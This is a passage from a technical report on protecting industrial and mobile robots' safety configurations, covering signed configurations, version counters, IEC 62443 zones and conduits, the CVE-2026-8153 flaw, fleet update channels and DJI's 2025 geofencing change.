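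Signatures are harder to organise for safety settings than for firmware. The manufacturer writes the firmware and can sign it once for every robot, but it cannot confirm that a speed limit is right for a site it has never seen. The integrator or the site therefore has to sign the safety configuration, and the robot needs a way to recognise that party's key.

Quarta and colleagues propose using certificates. Each robot leaves the factory with the manufacturer's public key installed. The manufacturer then signs a certificate for each customer, linking that customer to a public key. When a file arrives, the robot uses the manufacturer's key to check the certificate, and the key in the certificate to check the file. Customers can sign files for their own robots but not for anyone else's, so a key stolen from one company does not endanger another's machines. A large operator could limit the risk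 further by using a separate key for each fleet.

The researchers designed this mainly for programs that customers write, and suggested using it for configuration files too. To keep programming convenient, they would require signatures on programs only in automatic mode, so a programmer could test changes in manual mode and sign the result afterwards. This would be a poor rule for safety limits, because in manual mode the programmer is often standing next to the arm, and the manual speed limit is itself one of the settings the researchers found exposed.

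Requiring signatures also slows down legitimate changes. If a gripper breaks at night and the replacement is longer, the technician needs a new configuration and someone authorised to sign it. A site that finds this too slow may leave the signing key permanently connected to a PC, much as people leave a key switch in the programming position.

### What a signature leaves open

A signature shows that somebody used the private key, but not that its rightful owner did. If the key is an ordinary file on an engineer's laptop, an intruder can copy it unnoticed and keep signing settings as long as the robots accept it. The remedy is to keep the key in hardware, such as a smart card that can create the key internally and never release it. The laptop sends the card a hash, the engineer enters a PIN, and the card returns the signature. Quarta and colleagues suggest connecting such a card to the robot's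 handheld pendant.

Keeping the signing key on a card prevents an intruder from copying it but not from misusing it. An intruder who controls the laptop can display one configuration and send the card the hash of another to sign. A signing device with its own screen helps, as does a rule that a second person must check and sign the file on a different computer. The site also needs a way to tell its robots to stop accepting a stolen key, and reaching all of them takes longer if some are rarely online.

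Old configurations cause a different problem, because their signatures remain valid. Suppose a site signs a limit of 1.5 m/s for an arm behind a fence. A year later it removes the fence and signs a new limit of 0.25 m/s. Anyone who can load files can put the old configuration back without forging a signature. A technician might do it by accident when restoring a backup.

A version counter prevents this. The signer puts a version number inside the signed file, say 12 for the fenced arm and 13 for the open one. The safety controller stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. If the site rebuilds the fence and wants to restore the old limit, somebody has to sign the old values again under version number 14, which gives the person responsible for safety a chance to review them.

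The counter works only if nobody can turn it back, so it needs memory that a factory reset does not clear and that the main controller cannot write to. Replacing the safety controller also creates a risk, because the new counter would start at zero and the controller would accept any signed file, however old. The signed file should also contain the robot's serial number. Otherwise, someone could take a valid configuration from an arm behind a fence and load it on an identical arm that works beside people.

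It also matters which computer checks the signature. The main controller is the one an intruder is most likely to control, and an intruder there can skip the check or report that it succeeded. That makes it a risky choice, even though it has a fast processor and receives the file from the network. The speed and position checks that Quarta and colleagues found on ABB's main controller could be bypassed in the same way.

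Flaws this severe still occur. In May 2026, Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) disclosed one, rated 9.8 out of 10, that let anyone who could reach a certain network service run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. The flaw could be exploited only if a site had enabled the service, and nobody was known to have exploited it. The company fixed it in software version 5.25.1. Universal Robots does not say whether an intruder could have used the flaw to change safety settings. But if a robot checked signatures on the computer running that operating system, an intruder could probably have disabled the check.

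The safety controller should therefore verify the file itself. The main controller can still receive the file and pass it on. The safety controller checks the signature, serial number and version number, and only then replaces the active settings. It should repeat the signature check at every start, in case someone has altered the stored copy directly. These checks need not slow its supervision of the arm, because they run only when a configuration is loaded or the robot starts.

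The safety controller's public key and firmware need the same protection. If an intruder can replace the key, the robot will accept whatever the intruder signs. If the controller accepts unsigned firmware, an intruder can load a version that performs no checks. The altered program on MiR's safety PLC would have defeated a signature check on the settings in this way.

A person who confirms the new values at the robot can also be misled if the main controller or the pendant produces the display. Quarta and colleagues altered the pendant's software to show manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. Displays can be wrong without an intruder too. Universal Robots' *SAFETY NOTICE* (2026) warned customers in March that some network services could be running when the robot's screen showed them as disabled. A confirmation step is more reliable if the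 safety controller supplies the displayed values and reads the person's answer from a switch wired directly to it. Quarta and colleagues recommend a hard-wired switch for critical changes to the robot's state.

Finally, a signed setting can be wrong. An engineer may type 2,500 mm/s instead of 250 and sign it, or sign values that suit the cell as drawn but not as built. The signature will be valid and the version number correct, so the safety controller will enforce the wrong limit unless on-site validation catches the error.

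Some manufacturers of safety equipment already ask for such tests alongside an identity check. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Concept* tells engineers to confirm that the safety parameters are correct before they generate an identifier for the program, to compare that identifier by hand after every deployment, and to test the complete system before operation. With digital signatures, a robot could enforce part of this sequence. The engineer who chose the values would sign the file, and the person who tested them at the robot would sign it too. The safety controller could hold the arm to a reduced speed until both signatures were present, as ABB's does when it has not synchronised. The tester could still sign without testing, but the signature would show whose key approved the limits.

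### What robot makers document today

No robot maker appears to have publicly documented digitally signed safety configurations, though some may use them without disclosing it. The public manuals mostly describe passwords, logs and checksums.

The "safety signature" on Rockwell Automation's controllers, like FANUC's signature numbers, is not a digital signature. While the safety program is unlocked, an engineer can delete the signature and generate another without a private key.

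Universal Robots has added several protections to PolyScope X, its newest robot software. According to the company's *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, network services are off when the robot arrives, and the robot logs security-relevant changes. The robot also has a digital certificate that lets other equipment confirm its identity, but the certificate does not show who approved the robot's speed limit. The company does not describe a signature on the safety configuration. In *Data security and customer resilience*, it reports that its development process is now certified under the industrial security standard IEC 62443. This certification covers how its engineers build and maintain products.

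In early 2024, the Japanese robot maker Yaskawa began adding an automatic checksum comparison to its HC series of collaborative arms. When a monitored safety file changes, the controller displays a message and keeps reminding the operator that the safety system is running in an altered state, but the message does not stop the robot.

Signatures on firmware are easier to find. *Firmware Integrity and Trust*, from the motor and motion controller maker Kollmorgen, explains that the company signs its controller firmware so that the controller runs only approved versions. Kollmorgen's *SAFE.DEVICECRC* describes a command that returns a CRC, a type of checksum, for the safety parameters in its drives.

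The difference probably has more to do with organisation than with technology. A manufacturer can sign firmware with a few keys that it keeps in one building. To sign safety configurations, it would have to issue keys to thousands of integrators and sites, replace lost ones, and help customers whose only authorised signer is away when a production line stops. It would also have to change the software inside a certified safety controller, and probably have it assessed again. This work makes an upgrade unlikely for robots already in use.

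## Separating safety controllers from other networks under IEC 62443

A site whose robots cannot check signatures can still limit which computers reach the safety controllers. The usual guide is IEC 62443, a series of security standards that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes for industrial control systems. The series is written for whole plants with equipment from many suppliers, so applying it inside a single robot takes some interpretation.

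### Zones, conduits and security levels

The IEC 62443 series divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between them. These zones are unrelated to the slow or forbidden areas in a robot's safety configuration. A committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA) introduced the terms long before the first standards appeared in 2007, according to ISA's *How to Define Zones and Conduits*. Every piece of equipment has to belong to a zone, as Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* explains, and one conduit can combine several communication channels. Somebody therefore has to list every route to a robot's safety controller, including those that technicians use once a year.

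Part 3-2 of the series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), sets out the procedure. An organisation defines the system it is assessing, divides it into zones and conduits, assesses the risk in each, gives each a target security level and documents the resulting requirements. The four levels describe the attacker that a zone should withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Illustrative case on a robot |
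|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody who causes harm casually or by accident | A technician loads the wrong configuration file |
| 2 | A deliberate intruder with simple means and general skills | Somebody finds a default password in a manual |
| 3 | A deliberate intruder with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial control systems | Somebody writes an altered program for a safety controller |
| 4 | A similar intruder with extensive resources and strong motivation | A well-funded group takes over a manufacturer's update server |

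Engineers also give safety functions a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, but that rating concerns the probability of a dangerous failure, so a controller with a high rating can still accept a default password.

Different zones can have different target security levels. In an example from L-com, a networking equipment supplier, a safety system has a target of level 3, while a less critical monitoring zone has a target of level 1.

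Choosing a security level means guessing how skilled and well equipped an intruder will be, and AI is changing both. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, all using known types of weakness. An assessor who chose level 2 because few intruders understand robots may need to reconsider. However, attacks on known weaknesses are better evidence that AI makes intruders' work faster and cheaper than that it gives them new specialist skill.

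Part 3-2 also has individual requirements for separating business systems, safety-related equipment and temporarily connected devices, such as maintenance laptops (IEC, 2020). Safety-related equipment should have its own zones. The separation may be physical, with no shared wiring, or logical, with a firewall or similar device blocking unwanted traffic on a shared network. An organisation that cannot separate its safety equipment has to treat the whole zone as safety-related, including any ordinary computers in it.

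### Requirements that affect safety settings

Part 3-3 lists what a control system must be able to do, and part 4-2 does the same for individual components. Both cover user authentication. Under part 4-2, a component at level 1 must authenticate its human users, and from level 2 it must also tell them apart. A code shared by every technician on a shift would not meet the level 2 requirement, but individual accounts like those on ABB's controllers could.

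Part 4-2 also requires an integrity check on software and configuration data. At level 1, a checksum such as a CRC may be enough. From level 2, the check must also cover authenticity, which means confirming that the data come from the expected source. A CRC cannot do that, so the component needs something like an authentication code or a digital signature. However, the standard lets a component rely on the surrounding system for this check, so a robot maker could leave it to the main controller, where an intruder could bypass it.

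Audit records must include configuration changes, backups and restores. If a technician restores a year-old backup with wider limits, the record should at least show when the restore happened.

Devices must also support updates, and from security level 2 they must verify each update before installing it. Supporting updates makes safety controllers harder to isolate, because the manufacturer has to leave some route into the safety zone so that flaws in their firmware can eventually be corrected.

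IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 63074, 2023) applies IEC 62443 to the safety controls of machines. It focuses on deliberate attacks that could make a machine unsafe and leaves aside those that only reduce its productivity or quality. A chapter added in 2023 covers protection against corruption, with clauses on multi-factor authentication, network architecture, portable devices, wireless communication and remote access. One annex covers events that should trigger a new security assessment, and another gives examples of how device suppliers, machine makers, integrators and users can share the information they need.

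IEC TS 63074 covers a risk that safety engineers' usual measure leaves out. IEC defines safety integrity as the probability that a control system satisfactorily performs its *specified* safety functions. Raising a speed limit changes what is specified without changing that probability. IEC TS 63074 addresses whether an attack could take away the ability to keep the machine operating safely, which a widened limit can do.

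It does not cover deliberate rewiring or the exchange of components, such as an intruder swapping in a new safety controller with its version counter at zero. It also does not cover the design of individual devices, for which a robot maker has to consult other documents, such as part 4-2 or EN 50742, a European machinery standard that also draws on IEC 62443.

### Zones for a mobile robot

A warehouse robot might, for example, have a cloud link, two laser scanners and three computers. An AI computer interprets camera images and chooses the route, and a motion controller turns the route into wheel speeds. Together, these two do the work of the main controller. A safety controller stops the robot when a scanner detects someone too close.

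The cloud servers are one zone, and the AI computer with its radio modem is another. (A stricter design would give the modem its own zone.) The motion controller and motor drives form a third zone, and the safety controller and scanners form a fourth. A technician's laptop is a fifth zone, but only while it is connected.

| Conduit | What may cross | What it should block |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud to AI computer | Destinations, maps, signed AI models and software | Anything meant for the safety zone |
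| AI computer to cloud | Logs, status, camera images | Passwords and keys |
| AI computer to motion controller | Target speed and direction in a fixed format, signed software; wheel speeds in return | Unsigned files, anything meant for the safety zone |
| Safety controller to motion controller | Stop state, active speed limit, configuration checksum | All messages in the other direction |
| Scanners to AI computer | Distance measurements for navigation | Commands and settings for the scanners |
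| Laptop to safety controller | Safety configuration files, safety firmware | Ordinary robot software and models |

The robot may also need smaller protective fields in a narrow aisle, so the motion controller needs some influence over the safety controller. Two on/off wires are enough to select one of four sets of fields that the integrator has already validated, and the safety controller never reads a new set from them. An intruder on the motion controller could still pick the wrong set, such as one with muted fields in an open area, so the safety controller should check the choice against something it measures itself. For example, it could refuse the smaller fields above a certain speed.

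In this design, a safety configuration file enters through the conduit from the laptop to the safety controller. A company with hundreds of robots might prefer to send it from the cloud. The file would then pass through the AI computer and the motion controller, and three conduits would have to allow it, including the one that currently carries nothing towards the safety controller. An intruder on either device could replace the file, and the safety controller could reliably reject the replacement only by checking a signature itself.

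### Flat networks inside robots

Many robots probably lack these internal boundaries. The manufacturer sells the robot as one product, and a single network switch inside may connect all its computers and scanners. This keeps the wiring simple and lets a technician reach every device through one connector. The scanners also help the robot navigate as well as protect people, so both the safety controller and the navigation computer need their data.

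MiR's procedure for reading checksums suggests that the robot has a shared internal network, because a technician who joins it can find both the scanners and the safety PLC. A shared internal network also made the default password that NIST recorded on an earlier MiR robot so dangerous.

Suppose a switch on a flat network connects three ordinary devices (the modem, the AI computer and the motion controller) and three safety devices (the safety controller and two scanners). Each ordinary device can contact each safety device, which makes nine two-way connections across the boundary between the two groups. The zone design above has three network connections across that boundary, and they carry data only outwards, from the safety controller to the motion controller and from each scanner to the AI computer.

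Under part 3-2, a robot with an undivided internal network is a single safety-related zone. The AI computer and modem would need the same target security level as the safety controller, and each new AI model would be a change inside a safety zone. The buyer can do little about this, because traffic between the robot's internal devices does not pass through the plant firewall.

A manufacturer can use a read-only conduit, which lets data leave the safety zone but not enter it. The strictest kind enforces this in hardware, for example with an optical fibre that has a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No request can travel back along the fibre, so the safety controller has to send its status unprompted, perhaps once a second. Remote support staff could then compare the checksum with the validated one without using a tool that can also change the settings.

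A cheaper version is a firewall that forwards requests to read data and drops requests to write it. The firewall has to recognise every kind of write request, and its software may have flaws. With either version, an intruder on the AI computer could alter the status before a person sees it. The safety controller can prevent this by signing its status messages and numbering them so that nobody can replay an old one.

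A separate service port goes further, because it connects to the safety controller and has no path to the rest of the robot. If the safety controller accepts new settings only through this port, an intruder who has taken over the AI computer through the cloud link cannot send them. Someone has to bring a laptop to the robot instead. The laptop may contain malware, which is one reason to put such devices in their own zone, as part 3-2 does. At 20 minutes per robot, changing the settings on 500 robots takes about 167 hours, so an operator may be tempted to leave a remote-access modem plugged into the port.

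### CVE-2026-8153 and network isolation

CVE-2026-8153, a flaw that Universal Robots disclosed in May 2026, is a useful test of network separation. It was in the Dashboard Server, a service in the company's PolyScope 5 software that lets other machines start programs, power the arm on and off and read its status. The service passed text from the network to the operating system without first making it harmless, so an intruder could run commands there. The flaw is rated 9.8 under version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities, and Universal Robots scores it at 9.3 under version 4.0.

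A remote attack is possible only if the site has enabled the service in the robot's menu and the attacker can reach it over the network. But in March, Universal Robots warned that software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 could run services that the menu showed as disabled. The robots ship with their network ports closed, which gives some protection to sites that never opened them. Version 5.25.1 fixes both problems.

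Universal Robots recommends that customers who cannot update at once place the robot behind a firewall, isolate it from business networks, switch off the Dashboard Server if nothing uses it, and allow access only from trusted computers. In IEC 62443 terms, this amounts to putting the robot in its own zone and limiting the conduit. CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) gives similar advice and cautions that virtual private networks, the encrypted connections many companies use for remote access, are only as secure as the devices that connect through them.

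The company's standing rules are stricter. Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Requirements* tells customers to allow no inbound connections from adjacent networks and to limit outgoing ones to the smallest relevant set. Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Hardening Guidelines* acknowledges that some of the robot's interfaces cannot authenticate or encrypt communication. Separation matters more for those interfaces because the network may be the only barrier.

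If a plant lets only the computer that coordinates the production cell contact the Dashboard Server, an intruder on an office PC has to take over that computer before using the flaw. The robot is as vulnerable as before, but far fewer machines can reach it. On a flat plant network, an intruder could use the flaw from any infected PC. CISA classifies the flaw as one that attackers could exploit automatically, so an intruder would not need to work on each robot by hand.

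Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, says in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that the networks around these robots often lack proper segmentation and that an attack could spread from one arm to a whole fleet. *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026), from the organisers of the large industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, similarly describes many production networks as loosely segmented. These descriptions are plausible, but neither source gives figures, and Claroty sells security products for such networks.

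Universal Robots' advisory establishes that an intruder could take over the computer that runs PolyScope. It does not mention the safety settings, so it does not establish that the intruder could widen a safety limit. The CVSS 4.0 score doesn't resolve this either. It rates the effects on systems beyond the vulnerable one as "none", but the scorers may have concluded that the safety controller was out of reach, counted it as part of the vulnerable system, or not considered it. A rating of "none" is hard to reconcile with Mens's warning about whole fleets.

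None of the service's normal commands listed in Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series* edits a safety limit. One command loads an "installation", a file with the robot's setup, but it fails if the installation "requires confirmation of safety". Presumably, somebody has to approve changed safety settings on the robot's own screen first.

But the flaw let an intruder run commands on the operating system instead of choosing from this list. If the safety controller itself rejects new settings until a person approves them, the intruder may be unable to change them. If it relies on PolyScope to get that approval, the intruder could perhaps fake it. Universal Robots' public documents don't specify whether the controller or PolyScope enforces the approval.

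Some normal commands also affect safety without changing any limit. A remote computer can release the arm from a protective stop after five seconds, restart the safety system after a fault, or switch between manual and automatic mode. Universal Robots tells users to inspect the cause of a stop before releasing it and to keep any device that switches modes near the robot, but the network connection cannot enforce either instruction. A plant that protects only the configuration file could still let a remote computer restart an arm while somebody is standing next to it.

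### Remote support and cloud AI

Robot operators have good reasons to keep adding connections. Hannover Messe lists AI quality inspection, fleet management, predictive maintenance and remote support among the uses that need data to flow, and calls disabling connectivity the wrong reaction. It also describes systems that can still communicate because they once had to and nobody dared to change that afterwards. A robot may start with one conduit and have six a few years later, each opened for a sensible purpose. This is a serious objection to relying on separation, because a zone drawing made at installation is a poor guide to the network after five years.

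However, most of these connections do not need to change safety settings. A remote technician diagnosing a fault needs logs and status, a fleet manager sends destinations, and a new AI model only has to reach the AI computer. A site can permit all of this and still block every write to the safety controller. So the number of conduits matters less than whether any of them can carry a safety configuration.

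A remote expert occasionally needs to change a safety setting, for instance after a technician replaces a scanner. The site could open a conduit for an hour, with somebody at the robot to confirm the new values and test them, and then close the conduit. Someone has to visit the robot for this, but validation requires a visit anyway.

Restricting a conduit by function is harder than restricting it by address or direction. A rule against inbound connections, like the one Universal Robots recommends, does not stop a robot from opening an outgoing connection to a fleet server and downloading an update. If the connection is encrypted, a plant firewall can show that the robot is exchanging data with an approved server, but not whether the robot is receiving an AI model or a new speed limit.

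Only a device that can read a download's contents can tell a new model from new safety settings. On the example robot, the AI computer decrypts the download, but an intruder may control that computer, so the final check has to be at the edge of the safety zone. This check works best if the manufacturer delivers models and safety settings as separate files. If both arrive in one package for the whole robot, an operator who wants the new model may have to accept the new settings too.

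## What fleet update channels can change on a robot

A single release can contain both robot software and new safety settings. MiR (2024) describes a release for its transport robots that included new robot software, fleet server improvements, battery firmware and a new safety configuration for two models. The battery firmware installs itself the next time the robot docks at a charger, but somebody has to download and apply the safety configuration separately. The changes a fleet channel can make therefore depend on how each kind of file is installed.

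### From build to restart

A robot receives an over-the-air update through a network instead of from a USB drive or a technician's laptop. Engineers at the manufacturer compile the software or export a trained AI model, test the result and pack the files together with a manifest. The manifest lists the files, their versions, the hardware they suit and usually their hashes. The manufacturer signs the package and uploads it to a server. Either the robot checks the server for updates at intervals, or an operator starts the update from a fleet screen.

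Intel's guide *OTA Updates* explains how to update the computer inside a mobile robot. An operator pastes a manifest into a web dashboard and sends it. One manifest can request both a new operating system and new firmware. The robot's computer fetches the files, installs them and reboots. It accepts files only from addresses on its list of trusted repositories, and if an address is missing, it needs a configuration update first. The list helps determine whose software the robot will run, so it needs protection much as a signing key does.

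Well-designed robots keep two copies of their software. The robot writes the new version into spare storage while it keeps working, then restarts from there when it is idle. If the new version fails to start, the robot goes back to the old one. This protects against a broken installation but not a wrong setting, because software with a badly chosen speed limit still starts normally.

Not every component has a spare copy. MiR's battery update takes two to five minutes, and the robot accepts no missions until it has finished. If the robot loses contact with the charger during the update, the battery may shut down permanently. On two models, a technician then has to remove the battery and repair it in another robot or with a service tool. In an earlier release note, from March 2024, MiR acknowledged that a previous battery update had installed itself without warning and could cause battery problems.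 Because operators can change a component's firmware this way without choosing to, they have good reason to ask what else an update package contains.

Operators cannot always decline an update. MiR (2023) required every robot connected to its fleet server to run the server's software version, so a site that upgraded the server had to upgrade all its connected robots too. This made it hard to try the new version on a few robots first. In *Software Updates*, Universal Robots tells customers that they must keep the software up to date for safe operation and that an update can change how the robot functions. It asks them to read the release notes because some changes affect safety.

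### What an update can contain

| Content | What it changes | Effect on the enforced limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI model weights | What the robot tries to do | None, but the robot may use more of the speed or force it already has |
| Application software and add-ons | Tasks, and how the robot carries them out | None, if the safety controller accepts no settings from them |
| Site maps and speed zones | Where the robot plans to go, and how fast | None |
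| Main controller firmware | Motion planning, position estimates, what the screen displays | None directly, but it may control the route by which new settings arrive |
| Component firmware, such as a battery's | How that component behaves | Usually none |
| Safety controller firmware | The program that compares motion with the limits | Could change or remove any of them |
| Safety configuration | The limits themselves | Direct |

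An AI model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB, while a speed limit stored as a 32-bit number takes up four bytes. If both arrive in one package, the recipient can't tell from the download's size or duration whether the limit has changed. To find out, they would need a list of changed settings or a comparison with the values from the last validation.

AI models and other updates increasingly use the same infrastructure. Feng and colleagues divide robots that learn into four layers and place over-the-air updates in the top one, along with the cloud computers that train models and the data that fleets send back. This is convenient for the manufacturer, which can use the same servers and accounts for everything. So the engineers who release a new model every few weeks may be using the same channel that somebody else uses, perhaps once a year, to update safety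 firmware.

Some AI models can change without any package reaching the robot. According to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update*, the American robot maker Boston Dynamics hosts the models that learn from the inspections of its four-legged robot, Spot. It can update them regularly without updating Orbit, its fleet management software. A site that records only installed software versions would not detect these changes. These models are for inspection, but a manufacturer could also host a model that directs motion. The limits in the safety controller would then be among the few parts of the system that stayed the same from week to week.

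Manufacturers also revise the safety configuration, often to reduce unnecessary stops. In 2023, two MiR models kept stopping while carrying shelves because their scanners detected the shelf legs. MiR released a new configuration file with larger cutouts around the legs, presumably parts of the protective field where the scanner ignores objects. MiR states that the file has no other effect on safety. New robots shipped with it, and owners of older ones could apply it if they had the problem. The 2024 file reduced the footprint of the same two models to make them more agile.

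Both changes were legitimate, and MiR had an obvious interest in getting them right. But they show that a manufacturer may have good commercial reasons to send less restrictive safety settings to many sites. A standard file also doesn't include an integrator's local adjustments. If a site has enlarged a protective field because people kneel on the floor to restock shelves, installing the new standard file could undo that.

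### Map zones and safety limits

A fleet map may show a red area that robots must not enter and a yellow area marked 0.5 m/s. These look much like the zones and speed limits in a safety configuration. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of mobile robots, describes map zones as polygons that set where robots can travel and how they behave there, including their maximum speed. An operator creates a zone by drawing its corners on the map and saving.

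The navigation software enforces these zones. It estimates the robot's position, often by matching scanner readings to the map, checks which zones contain that position, and plans the route and speed accordingly. A zone works only if the map, the position estimate and the software are all correct, and the safety controller normally checks none of them.

MiR's *Safety functions overview* lists what the MiR250's safety system checks. The system stops the robot if it exceeds its speed limit, if a person is in the protective field, or if someone presses an emergency stop button. It also selects the protective field to suit the robot's speed. While the fields are muted, it stops the robot if either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 m/s. MiR gives a failure rate for each function. The rate for detecting people is 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 155 years of continuous running. The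 document does not list map zones or give a failure rate for them.

A robot's position estimate can be wrong. MiR's June 2024 release fixed a fault that gave a robot an incorrect position after somebody recorded a new map over the active one. Suppose a slow zone begins 3 m before a doorway, and a robot approaches at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and should pass the door at 0.5 m/s. It needs about 1.9 m to slow down, so the zone is long enough. If the estimate places the robot 1.5 m further back than it really is, it starts braking only 1.5 m from the door and passes through at 1 m/s, twice the intended speed. The scanners still work, and a person inside the protective field will still trigger a stop.

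An update can also change what a zone does without altering the map. MiR (2023) warned customers moving from version 2 to version 3 of its software that the change affected how robots and zones behave, and referred them to a migration guide. The June 2024 release added a command that other software can use to delete all site data from a robot. That data probably includes the map, in which case the command would also delete the map's zones.

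MiR calls for physical barriers as well as map zones around serious hazards. In the quick start guide for the MiR250, MiR (2023) tells customers to mark every descending staircase as a forbidden zone and to put physical barriers around any staircase in the robot's operating area. If the staircase is not close to that area, a forbidden zone may be enough. An integrator who counts on a map zone to keep robots away from people is in effect using it as a safety limit, and anyone with access to the fleet map can remove it.

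### Three designs for safety settings

Manufacturers can give a fleet update channel one of three levels of access to a robot's safety configuration. They can give it no access, so that the safety controller accepts changes only by another route, such as a separate service port. They can let the channel deliver a new configuration that stays inactive until a person at the robot confirms it. Or they can let a remote user both deliver and activate the configuration, with passwords and user accounts as the only barrier.

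None of the makers considered here clearly documents that fleet updates cannot change its robots' safety settings. MiR probably comes closest. *AMR e cybersecurity*, on its Italian site, describes strict partitioning between safety-critical components and the rest, but does not specify whether this means separate wiring, a firewall or just separate programs. A companion page in Korean, *AMR 및 사이버 보안*, describes secure over-the-air updates for MiR's robots but does not list what the updates contain.

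MiR's release notes are more informative. The new safety configuration from 2023 could be downloaded from the robot's web interface once the robot had the matching software. To apply it, a technician needed the latest version of SICK's Safety Designer, the program that also displays the checksums. So the file could arrive with an ordinary software update, but applying it required a different program. This resembles local confirmation, except that MiR does not state that the technician must be standing next to the robot.

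SICK's *Safety Configuration Deployment* also describes software that transfers finished configurations to many safety devices in succession, by USB or Ethernet. A company can build this software into an automated process. SICK recommends it for series production and maintenance, and does not mention MiR. But it shows that using a separate program does not in itself require anyone to walk to each robot, if a computer can reach the robots' scanners and has the necessary passwords.

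A scanner can enforce part of the missing step. According to SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), the manual for an outdoor safety scanner, the scanner starts its safety function automatically only if somebody has verified the configuration. If nobody has, a technician can start it manually for a test that ends after a set time. This is stricter than ABB's warning message for an unlocked configuration. This requirement would amount to local confirmation if the scanner accepted verification only from someone beside it.

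The newest version of MiR's fleet software adds protection for the server. MiR lists a signed installation file, an audit log, and certificates that each robot and the server use to identify each other. It also aligns the product with security level 3 of IEC 62443 part 4-2. MiR's *Evaluate cybersecurity* tells customers to check the installer's signature before running it, and warns that an intruder in the system could operate robots remotely. The signature covers the fleet software, but MiR does not state whether the safety configuration file is also signed.

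The clearest case of a fully remote change is on ABB's controllers, where an authorised user can load and activate new safety limits from RobotStudio. ABB says its Remote Access service lets its own or a partner's staff configure, program and diagnose robots from anywhere with the standard PC tool, as if they were on site, provided the customer gives permission and the connection meets certain security conditions. ABB's description does not mention safety settings, so it is unclear whether a remote session can load them.

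Some of ABB's safeguards would also apply to remote changes. According to ABB, editing a safety configuration file with anything other than RobotStudio makes it invalid, and the robot cannot run with it. This does not prevent someone from loosening the settings in RobotStudio itself. Restoring a full backup restores the safety settings only if the user ticks a box to include them. On robots that supervise their payload, a restart leaves the payload undefined, and a person then has to verify it in manual mode at reduced speed. A remote change that needs a restart would therefore bring someone to such a robot, but they would be there to check its payload, not its speed limits.

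ABB offers a separate service that automatically backs up robot controllers remotely, for fast recovery after software problems. ABB's system backups include the safety configuration, so the service may also collect a site's past safety settings in one place. That would help with comparing a robot's settings with their validated values.

UR Connect, Universal Robots' cloud service for its arms, similarly combines central management of software updates, automatic backups, a way to return to earlier versions, and remote adjustments from a browser. The revision history in the company's guide to the service, *UR Connect* (2024), shows that remote access was added in November 2024 and a view-only mode the following March, which suggests that an ordinary session allows more than viewing. The robot connects through the factory's network or an optional 4G router. Traffic through the router may bypass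 the plant's firewall, in which case the site cannot use that firewall to limit what the service does.

Universal Robots does not state whether someone in a remote session can enter the safety password that protects the limits, or whether returning to an earlier software version also restores the earlier safety settings. Its *PolyScope X Software Update* describes installation from a USB drive, which requires someone at the robot, but other methods may exist.

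Public descriptions of fleet software for legged and humanoid robots contain even less about safety settings. According to one Robot Report article, Spot can receive over-the-air updates from Orbit 5.0 onwards, and customers can run Orbit in the cloud or on their own premises. A second, *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 with new Spot Cam* (2026), dates version 5.1 to January 2026. Neither article covers how Spot's safety settings change. Agility Robotics manages its humanoid, Digit, through a cloud platform, Agility Arc, which assigns work to robots and connects them to warehouse systems. The company's general descriptions of Arc do not appear to cover safety settings either.

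Other humanoid makers also advertise remote learning. When Boston Dynamics introduced the production version of Atlas in January 2026, it promised that a task learned by one robot could quickly pass to the whole fleet. 1X has told buyers of its home robot, NEO, that it will gain abilities through software updates. Both promises are about what the robots can do, and neither specifies whether the same channel can also change the limits on their speed or force.

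| Product | What the maker describes | How safety settings change | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiR robots and MiR Fleet | Robot software, maps, battery firmware; a safety file may come with the release | A technician applies the file with SICK's program | Separate activation, but not necessarily at the robot |
| ABB OmniCore with Remote Access | Configuration, programming and diagnosis from a PC | An authorised user loads them from a PC | Fully remote from RobotStudio; not stated for Remote Access |
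| UR Connect | Software updates, backups, earlier versions, remote adjustments | Safety password on the robot; remote sessions not covered | Not stated |
| Boston Dynamics Orbit | Software updates for Spot, AI models in the cloud | Not stated | Not stated |
| Agility Arc | Work assignment, links to warehouse systems | Not stated | Not stated |
| 1X NEO | New abilities through software updates | Not stated | Not stated |

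The missing entries could mean that a channel cannot reach the safety settings and the maker saw no need to say so, but they could equally mean that it can reach them. A buyer can find out by asking the maker whether any remote account can load a safety configuration and what must happen at the robot before that configuration takes effect.

### DJI's no-fly zones in 2025

A manufacturer has already loosened a limit on many machines at once. On 13 January 2025, the Chinese drone maker DJI announced a change to its geofencing in the United States. Until then, geofencing had kept its drones out of certain restricted areas, such as those around airports, unless the pilot obtained permission to unlock them. After the change, the pilot saw a warning in the flight app and could dismiss it and fly on. DJI had made a similar change in several European countries the year before.

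DJI was within its rights, because US law did not require manufacturers to build in geofencing and the company had introduced it voluntarily. It argued that responsibility belongs to the pilot, that the new zones matched the aviation authority's data, and that drones now broadcast an identification signal that lets the authorities find offenders. Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, objected that the change could have a large effect on safety, especially among pilots who know little about airspace rules. Flying in those areas without authorisation remained illegal.

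DJI did not say in its announcement how many drones the change affected, though it had by far the largest share of the American market. The company did not need to deceive anyone or break into anything to make the change. A signature check would have accepted it, because DJI owned the software.

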